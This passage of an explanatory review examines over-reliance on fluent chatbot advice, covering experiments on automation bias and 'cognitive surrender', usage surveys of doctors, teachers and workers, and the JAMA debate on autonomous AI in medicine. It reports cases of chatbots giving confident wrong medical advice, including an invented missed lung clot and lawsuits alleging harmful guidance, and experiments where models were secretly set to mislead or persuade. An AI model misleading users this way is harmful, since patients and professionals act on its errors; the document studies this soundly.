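# Over-trust in fluent AI advice and its effect on human judgement in health, education and work

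## What it means to rely on fluent AI advice

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in written language. ChatGPT and its main rivals run on LLMs. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, doctors, patients, teachers, lawyers and managers have begun to ask these systems for advice on decisions they used to base on their own judgement or a colleague's. The advice is often right, but wrong advice usually reads just as well, because fluency (how smooth, clear and confident a text is) does not depend on truth. Psychologists and computer scientists study when people follow the advice, when they reject it, and how well they tell good advice from bad.

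In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a sharp pain on one side of her chest that gets worse when she breathes in. The spot hurts when the doctor presses it. The doctor types a summary into a chatbot, including the woman's contraceptive pill and her long flight last week. The chatbot replies in four tidy paragraphs that sound like a good colleague. According to the reply, the most likely cause is inflamed cartilage where the ribs meet the breastbone, which fits the tenderness, and her age and normal heart tracing make a heart problem unlikely. It recommends rest and ibuprofen. But she has a blood clot in her lung, which a tender chest wall does not rule out, and the reply doesn't mention the pill or the flight. The doctor had been thinking of ordering a scan but sends her home without one.

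Real patients have made similar complaints. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a Florida man's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He alleges that the chatbot's medical advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly led to his death from a clot of this type. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication also sued OpenAI in October.

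### Why wrong answers read as well as right ones

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces "hallucinations", meaning false or unfaithful output, to this process. Developers train the models further, and many systems now search the web or work through a problem at length before answering, which removes many errors. But the model produces the grammar, the order of the points and the assured tone in the same way whether or not the content is true. If the first sentence of a reply names inflamed cartilage, the most likely next sentences support that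 explanation.

Cautious wording is of limited help to readers. Models generate phrases like "most likely" just as they generate the rest of their text, and Liu and colleagues note that models' expressions of uncertainty often match their real accuracy poorly. LLMs also produce a lot of new text quickly, which makes checking it laborious and may lead readers to mistake length or polish for accuracy. Experiments on wording test directly whether readers make this mistake.

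Older decision aids gave a score or an alert, such as a sepsis risk of 0.82 or a circle on a mammogram. These could also be wrong, and a wrong circle looks the same as a right one. But a circle comes without reasons, so a doctor who wants them has to go back to the image. The hospital can also count how many of the circled areas turned out to be cancer. A chatbot includes reasons in its reply, and nobody has a similar count for a question that a doctor typed once, in their own words, about one patient.

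People also over-rely on AI when it gives only a bare label, so any effect of fluent wording adds to an existing tendency. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her co-authors. Doctors judged how well a treatment for a fictitious disease worked in patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to it. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well and equally so in both groups, yet the doctors rated it highly effective for the "highly sensitive" patients. In the second, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment. The doctors missed that too, and did about as well as lay people had in an earlier study. Viñas and her co-authors accept that the effect may be weaker in real practice, particularly in specialties where doctors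 keep adjusting the treatment.

### The terms

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, as the doctor does in sending the woman home. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. If the chatbot had named the clot and the doctor had dismissed it, she would still have gone home. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard because users must know, in each case, something they consulted the AI to find out.

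Researchers do not all define "over-reliance" in the same way. Liu and colleagues quote one definition that covers any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation, and a narrower one that adds the condition that "the person would have made a better choice on their own". Under the narrower definition, it matters what the doctor would have done without the chatbot. If she had never considered a clot, the chatbot would have failed to help her patient but would not have made her judgement worse. She was about to order a scan, so the advice did harm.

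Three other terms name tendencies that can produce these mistakes:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and checking. The doctor stops asking about risk factors because an answer is already on the screen.
- Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when one knows it to be more accurate than people. It leads to under-reliance.
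- Anchoring is the pull of the first answer seen on the answer finally given. It needs no machine. A colleague's guess in the corridor can do the same, and a doctor who reads the chatbot's diagnosis first may go on to examine the patient with cartilage in mind.

Of the three, automation bias has been a concern about machines the longest. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s, following work on cockpit automation in which people missed problems that the system failed to flag and acted on false alerts that other instruments contradicted. In the following decade, researchers in London found a similar pattern in computer-aided breast screening. Mammogram readers who used the software caught fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than readers who worked without it.

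Trust is an attitude, while reliance is an action that an observer can record. The two tend to occur together. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 69% of adults who had used AI for advice on their physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, against 18% of those who had not. But people can also rely on AI without trusting it much. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, which Healthcare Dive reported, more than 20% of respondents used chatbots for health questions at least sometimes, yet only 18% rated the chatbots extremely or very accurate. People also have reasons other than trust to consult AI. Among the health users in KFF's poll, 65% gave wanting a quick answer as a major reason, and 19% said they could not afford to see a provider. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing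 what people do, since a doctor may sincerely say that chatbots are unreliable and then act on a chatbot's advice.

### How experiments measure reliance

To measure over-reliance, experimenters need cases in which they know the AI is wrong. Waiting for natural errors is slow, so most experimenters plant them. Liu and colleagues built a chat program on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, inserted plausible false statements into its replies, and gave it to 77 people from two universities. Each participant took a quiz that involved ranking items by their importance for survival, summarised an article, and planned a trip. The researchers chose these tasks so that participants would need common sense to catch the errors in the quiz, the article itself to catch those in the summary, and outside sources to catch those in the travel plan. They measured over-reliance by how much the planted statements appeared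 in or influenced each participant's final work.

Participants also installed a browser extension that logged their clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and pasting, so the researchers could see how people relied on the chatbot, as well as how much. Participants with low over-reliance read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. Those with high over-reliance skipped that first reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's reply. Some of them hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false statement.

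The researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits so tight that they would need it. These conditions may resemble a busy clinic, but they push people towards reliance, so we can infer little from the resulting rates about people who have plenty of time and can choose whether to use a chatbot.

When a participant gives the same wrong answer as the AI in a study with planted errors, the AI may have caused the mistake, or the participant may have made it without the advice. To distinguish the two, experimenters record one answer before the advice and another after it. A participant who switches from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice has over-relied on the AI, even on the narrower definition. A participant who starts with a wrong answer and keeps it after seeing the right one has under-relied.

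Where the answer is a number, the shift itself can serve as the measure. Researchers call it the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 20%, the AI gives 60%, and the doctor then settles on 50%. The weight the doctor gave the advice is (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean the doctor adopted it. Whether a high weight is good depends on how accurate the advice was.

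Before-and-after designs require people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which makes them think. In ordinary use, many people read the AI's answer first and never form their own, so these experiments may understate over-reliance outside the laboratory.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, an AI gets 85 right. A doctor follows 80 of the 85 right answers and 11 of the 15 wrong ones. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers followed, is 73%, and under-reliance, the share of right answers rejected, is 6%. The doctor agrees with the AI in 91 cases. A hospital that logged only agreement would see a doctor usually following a fairly accurate tool, which sounds sensible, but would miss that the doctor caught only 4 of the 15 errors.

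Very different users can have the same 91% figure. In the table, User A is the one just described, and the others are variations. The last column gives the best possible result, because it assumes that each case has one right answer and that a user who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one.

| User | Right answers followed (of 85) | Wrong answers followed (of 15) | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final answers right, at best |
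|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 11 | 91% | 73% | 6% | 84 |
| B | 85 | 6 | 91% | 40% | 0% | 94 |
| C | 76 | 15 | 91% | 100% | 11% | 76 |
| D | 85 | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 85 |

User B improves on the AI by nine cases and User C does worse than it by nine, with identical agreement. User D is the awkward one. D follows everything, has the worst possible over-reliance, and still finishes ahead of A, who at least tries to check. A's checking rescues four cases and spoils five. For someone who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and who would get fewer than 85 right alone, following every time is the best policy available. An over-reliance rate therefore means little until one also knows how often the AI errs and how good the user is without it. (Nor are all errors equal: one missed clot may matter more than several needless scans.)

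Recording User A's first answers would show how often A gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Suppose that in the 11 cases where A followed wrong advice, A's first answer was right in five and wrong in six. The broad definition would count all 11 cases as over-reliance, while the narrow one would count only the five.

The example also shows why experimenters plant many errors. With only fifteen wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from roughly 48% to 89%. Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate then describes how people behave with a less accurate tool than the one they actually have. Participants who notice several mistakes may also start checking in a way they never would at work.

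### How many people use these tools

Surveys measure use, which is weaker than reliance, because a doctor who asks a chatbot and ignores the reply still counts as a user. They do show how many decisions reliance on AI advice could affect.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), carried out in January and February, found that 72% of US physicians had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The headline figure is higher, at 81%, because it also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, which was three times the 2024 share. Help with diagnosis was less common, at 17%.

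British figures are lower and older. The Royal College of Physicians surveyed its members in June 2025 and found that 16% used AI in clinical practice every day, 15% used it weekly and 30% never did. Of the 305 who answered a question about tools, 69% were putting clinical questions to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot through personal access. Only 571 of the 18,808 people the college emailed, about 3%, answered the question on frequency, so doctors interested in AI may be over-represented. Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* describes a poll of more than 2,100 UK general practitioners, in which 28% used AI for work and 11% relied solely on tools they had found themselves. In Ireland, EY (2026) and the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland put AI use at 58%, mostly of generative tools, and clinical reasoning was among the main purposes.

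About a third of American adults take health questions to a chatbot. KFF found in February and March 2026 that 32% had done so in the past year for physical or mental health. In June, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported that 34% used them for at least one of eight health reasons, with 25% trying to work out what was causing symptoms and 15% deciding whether to see a doctor. In the same survey, 51% of adults said they use chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, 2026). Only 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of these patients therefore had no professional check on what they read, though some of them presumably had no serious health problem.

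The figures for teachers are less reliable. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports a poll of 11,500 educators worldwide by TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials. The 80% includes 22% who had tried AI only once or twice, and about a fifth of the respondents were administrators or support staff. In the University of Illinois' *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI*, 68% of nearly 900 teachers had used AI in the past 12 months, but the researchers did not weight the answers to match the state's teachers. Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,069 US public school teachers in early 2026. Across ten tasks that teachers might use AI for, about a third received no guidance from their school's administrators, and 48% received only informal guidance.

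Two recurring US surveys give similar figures for AI use at work. Gallup found that 52% of workers used AI on the job in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% used it daily (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026). *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports 45.2% for May among adults aged 18 to 64, up from 40.7% six months earlier. Office staff probably use AI more than these averages, since Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* found in 2025 that people in knowledge-based jobs used it more than frontline workers did. The most common uses are writing, research and problem-solving (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Generative AI still accounts for only 6.3% of total work hours (Nordqvist, 2026).

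## The view that people trust AI advice too much

Researchers who think people over-trust AI mostly accept that its advice is good on average, but they worry about the cases where it is wrong. They think the qualities that make AI advice useful also make its errors harder to notice, so a person whose job is to catch mistakes will miss many of them.

### The argument

To check the chatbot's reply about the woman with chest pain, the doctor would have to work through the possible causes and risk factors herself, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid. People tend to skip such work unless they have a reason to do it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Gideon Nave, a researcher at the Wharton School, gives the example of multiplying 1,347 by 12, which most people would do for $100 but many would not bother to do without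 the money.

Clumsy wording or a colleague's hesitation can prompt someone to check advice, but LLMs seldom give such signs when they are wrong. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) describes an operations manager who writes emails in Hebrew, has an LLM translate them into Thai, and sends them to colleagues in Thailand. He cannot tell whether the translation keeps his tone or even his meaning, but its fluency makes checking feel "almost unnecessary". According to the article, warning users that the system may make mistakes leaves them formally responsible but does little to change what they do.

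Even people who have to give reasons for accepting AI advice may not examine it closely. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students wrote justifications for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions about their own proposals. When students accepted flawed suggestions, they most often wrote a short, vague endorsement. Some instead repeated the suggestion's stated benefits, such as better flow, without considering whether it suited their proposal.

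Experience with a mostly reliable system then gives people less reason to check its advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In one of the four experiments, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 model or another person, and participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant but was right only half the time. GPT-5 persuaded participants 90% of the time if all its earlier answers had been right, and 55% of the time if half of them had been. A perfect record made little difference for human advisers (51% against 45%).

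However, when GPT-5 was right about half the time, it persuaded people 74% of the time before they had any record to judge it by. Jones and colleagues suggest that trust mostly starts high and falls when people see errors. When participants never saw the correct answers, a model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. Ordinary users also seldom find out promptly whether advice was right. But the researchers had instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible, so everyday rates are probably lower.

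Trust may also spread from one task to another. Steven Shaw, who works with Nave, told The Capitol Forum that people who find AI reliable for coding may start to rely on it for questions about mental health, where its accuracy could be very different.

Suppose an employee has to check 50 AI-drafted letters a day, and one letter in 100 contains a serious error. At five minutes each, the checking takes just over four hours a day and finds one error every two days on average. The letter with the error looks like the other 99. After a few weeks, many people would start to skim and could miss the next error.

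This concern is much older than LLMs. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) links it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" and to later findings that people pay less attention to automated channels. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* gives examples involving pilots, physicians and military operators. In each, the system had usually worked, and the people using it had stopped questioning it by the time it failed.

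### System 3 and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, offer a theory of how people come to trust AI advice too much. They start from a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised between System 1, which is fast, intuitive thinking, and System 2, which is slow, effortful reasoning. They add System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI system. It looks analytical, like System 2, but takes the user almost no effort, like System 1.

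People can use System 3 in two ways. In "cognitive offloading", they hand a particular task to a tool but keep thinking about the problem, as someone does with a calculator. In "cognitive surrender", they adopt the AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be most likely when the answer is fluent and confident and takes little effort to get.

### The experiments

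They tested the theory in three preregistered experiments, publishing their predictions and methods in advance. Participants answered seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

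Participants with AI access had a chat window running GPT-4o beside each puzzle. They could ignore it or ask it anything. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. Both figures for chatbot users include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Correct advice therefore added about 25 percentage points and wrong advice took away about 14. Access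 also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave then pooled the data from all three experiments and a small online sample, for a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials (one trial is one person answering one puzzle). When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time. In the other 7.1% of cases, they rejected its answer but gave a different wrong answer.

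The second experiment tested time pressure. All 485 participants had the chatbot for every puzzle but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But it barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). In the pooled data, hurried participants rejected the chatbot's wrong advice and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time.

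The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The table compares this group with the unpaid group and with the first experiment.

| Group | Solved with no chatbot | Solved when chatbot was right | Solved when chatbot was wrong | Wrong advice overruled, if consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
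| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

Payment and feedback together more than doubled the rate of overruling. Yet these participants still did much worse with a wrong chatbot (45.5%) than with none (64.2%). The gap is actually wider than in the unpaid group, apparently because people who were trying harder had more right answers to lose. (Each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

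People who trusted AI more were more easily misled. In the first experiment, a participant whose score on a short trust questionnaire was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence accepted more of its advice. Both results are correlations, so they do not show that trust caused people to accept the advice.

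### How much of the 73% was harm

The 73.2% figure overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, so many of the people who accepted it would have given that answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before the advice, so they cannot count how many switched from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one. That count is the stricter measure of automation bias that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes.

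Their first experiment allows a rough estimate of how often wrong advice replaced a right answer. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the whole loss came from those puzzles, accuracy on them fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So out of 100 people who consulted a wrong chatbot, about 80 followed it, and about 27 of those gave up a right answer they would otherwise have found. The estimate assumes that people who opened the chat would have done as well alone as the group without one. On the narrow definition of over-reliance, then, following wrong advice did harm in only about a third of cases, though that is still a large effect given that people were free to ignore the chat.

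### Whether surrender differs from automation bias

Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias refers to particular errors people make with automated tools, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. But the usual definition of automation bias is already broad, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists mental shortcuts among its causes. Surrender does differ in that it also covers people who accept a correct answer without thinking.

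The experiments are poorly suited to testing that difference because they mainly recorded people's answers and confidence. Someone who checked the chatbot's reasoning carelessly and agreed with it looks the same as someone who never checked. Shaw and Nave also apply the label "offloading" to everyone who overruled a wrong chatbot and solved the puzzle. This fits their own definition badly, because these people rejected the tool's answer and found another.

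A similar doubt applies to System 3, because a doctor who asks a colleague is also using reasoning outside her own brain. When The Capitol Forum put a version of this point to Nave and Shaw, Nave replied that AI is easy to use, always available and never tired, and Shaw added that it covers far more subjects than any one expert. These differences probably make people defer more often, but automation bias can explain that without a third system. The finding on confidence is a more useful addition. Nave considers the main result to be the combination of doing worse than without AI and feeling surer.

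### Objections, and what survives them

The most obvious objection is that the chatbot was wrong half the time. Current models almost never miss puzzles like these, so someone who always followed them would get nearly every puzzle right. Even in the first experiment, access to the chatbot helped on average. If p is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, people with access do as well as people without it when 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8, which gives p = 0.36. Any chatbot that is right more often than that improves the average, provided people use it in the same way. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and those who think people trust AI too little also start from this premise.

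The stakes in the experiments were also tiny, since a wrong answer hurt nobody. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw calls them "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. He wants field studies in medicine, law and education to come next.

Another set of experiments avoids the problem of intuitive wrong answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. The AI was nearly always wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. When no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from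 27.5% to 9.2%. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers. Gaining or losing 10 cents per answer helped only partly. With reminders of the payment on every question, people declined 8% of the questions with AI and 41% without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and it is reasonable to ask an AI about a film. The more worrying result is that they did not realise the AI was weak on this subject. Their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without AI.

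The objections defeat any general claim that people should stop deferring to AI. They are less reassuring for an organisation that depends on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to spot. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer rejects a fifth of its wrong answers, as Shaw and Nave's unpaid participants did. Human review then reduces the error rate to 1.6% at best, or to about 1.2% if the reviewer rejects 42% of the wrong answers, as the paid participants did.

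Those rates come from a test in which half of the answers were wrong. If people do stop looking for errors when they are rare, reviewers of a more accurate system would catch an even smaller share, but neither set of experiments tested this. Professionals may catch more because they know their subject, and trials with physicians have examined whether they do. But a diagnosis takes much longer to check than the price of a ball.

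## The view that people trust capable AI too little

User A, the imaginary doctor in the worked example, did slightly worse by checking the AI's answers than by approving them all. Some researchers expect this to become the usual result of human review in medicine. They accept that AI makes mistakes but think that doctors make more, and that a doctor who overrules a good system will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

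The best-known statement of this view is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay in the medical journal JAMA on 17 August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla (2026) predict that AI working alone will give better care than doctors at the thinking parts of medicine, and better care than doctors who use AI. The lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House health adviser.

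Most leaders of the medical profession take the opposite position. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI assists doctors, and the American College of Physicians wants to limit AI to a supporting role. Robert Wachter, a physician who wrote *A Giant Leap*, a book on AI in healthcare, expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors think AI-only care would be the better of the two.

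### Five tasks and a rule

The essay covers five cognitive tasks at which, its authors argue, AI already equals or beats doctors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describe the main evidence for each:

- **Gathering information.** Physicians judged 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE, a Google system, favourably at drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for human doctors.
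- **Diagnosis.** OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
- **Choosing tests.** A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. The doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- **Prescribing treatment.** AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of its simulated cases, and primary care physicians did so in 37%.
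- **Managing chronic disease.** People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. Under standard care it took more than 56.

Only in the insulin trial did an AI help to manage patients who then lived with the results.

A doctor who overruled only the wrong answers would improve any AI system, so even if AI is better at all five tasks, a reviewer does not necessarily do harm. Emanuel and his co-authors therefore add the rule that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. Emanuel explained the reasoning to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time and so makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. A doctor who catches that mistake but wrongly overrules two other answers leaves patients worse off. As the AI improves, the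 doctor has fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to wrongly overrule.

The authors give two reasons why doctors would overrule correct AI answers. One is algorithm aversion, which they describe as strongest among highly trained experts. The other is that doctors' skills may fade as they rely on AI, making their corrections less reliable.

They also cite chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs. These dates fit their prediction better than the rule. But if teams stayed ahead for some years after programs had overtaken people, a person can sometimes improve the results of a machine that outperforms them. Chess also differs from medicine because players see the whole board, whereas a patient may forget to mention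 the long flight.

The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few studies since 2024 found doctors equal to AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat and cases with unusual features. It also acknowledges that LLMs still behave unpredictably when researchers try to make them fail, and that surgery and childbirth need human hands. It exempts radiology too, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. It predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

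People who hold this view are less even-handed with studies that go against them. Epocrates reports that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet much of their own evidence also comes from models that developers have since replaced. This double standard is defensible when the question is accuracy, because if an old model beat doctors, a newer one probably would too. It is harder to defend when the question is how well doctors work with AI, since doctors may have learned to use it better since then.

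### The authors' interests

Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary-care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. The fourth author, Abe Baker-Butler, is a research fellow who works with Emanuel. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an essay he later co-wrote, Vinod Khosla discloses his stake in his son's start-up and describes it as a company where doctors supervise AI assistants. Such a company would presumably save money if it could drop the supervision.

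The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a poor defence of the practice, but he is right that a financial interest doesn't settle the argument. Anyone can check the evidence for the rule about human review, because it comes from other people's published experiments.

### What the pooled experiments show

The main evidence offered for the rule is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI that did not generate text. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

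In October 2026, two months after the essay, the same three researchers published a much larger analysis of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies and to extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. An effect size expresses the difference between two groups on a scale that allows comparison between experiments. Theirs is Hedges' g:

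g = J × (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for a bias in small samples. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks, a g of 0.5 would be a difference of about 5 marks.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis, g (95% interval) | 2026 analysis, g (95% interval) |
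|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On that exam, people with AI in the 2026 analysis would score about 5 marks more than people without it, but 3.5 marks less than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. The shortfall looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

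The negative figure is based on much less data than the positive one, only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The baseline is also demanding, because it uses the higher score in each experiment, whether from people alone or AI alone. Picking the higher score partly selects for luck, which biases the comparison against the combination by an unknown amount.

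The results also vary widely. About 94% of the variation in the second comparison reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular clinic.

The −0.35 figure also doesn't measure distrust, because it combines experiments in which the AI was stronger with experiments in which people were. If people were stronger and did worse with the AI than alone, the AI had misled them, which is what critics of over-trust complain about. The shortfall could come from people rejecting good advice only where the AI was stronger, and even there they might have asked bad questions or misread the answers. The 2024 result, which found losses where the AI was stronger, comes closer to supporting the JAMA authors' view.

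The 2026 analysis found that people gained most from AI, compared with working alone, when the AI was stronger than they were. This complicates the argument for leaving decisions to AI where it outperforms doctors, because those doctors are also the ones it helps most. A hospital that cannot yet let AI act alone, for legal or practical reasons, still has a strong case for giving these doctors AI to work with.

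Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. Combinations of a person and an AI did better on both comparisons when each handled different parts of the task. Compared with working alone, people gained more when the AI explained its answers, and online crowdworkers gained less than other participants. These findings are leads for further experiments, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. For example, an experiment that divided the labour may also have had a better interface or more skilled participants.

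AI agents did most of the work on the analysis, and the human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions on which papers to include. It also checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no errors. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Among the comparisons with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can be a sign of publication bias.

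For clinical work, the JAMA article cites a 2025 review of 52 studies. According to Medical Economics, the review concluded that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor surpassed the better of the two. This shows that the doctors added nothing measurable to the AI's performance, but it doesn't show that they made it worse.

### Two trials with the same cases

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues did much to start this debate. They gave physicians written cases and let some of them use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the physicians who used it.

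Distrust is one explanation. Another is that many of the doctors didn't know how to question an LLM, and so never saw the answers that the researchers' careful prompt produced. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), who included some of the same researchers, tested whether a better way of working with the LLM would help. They reused the vignettes and scoring scheme with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine. They instructed GPT-4 to give its own analysis, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and comment on each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

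The researchers assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 to answer first using conventional resources and then see the AI's analysis. They used the second group's first answers to measure how doctors scored without AI.

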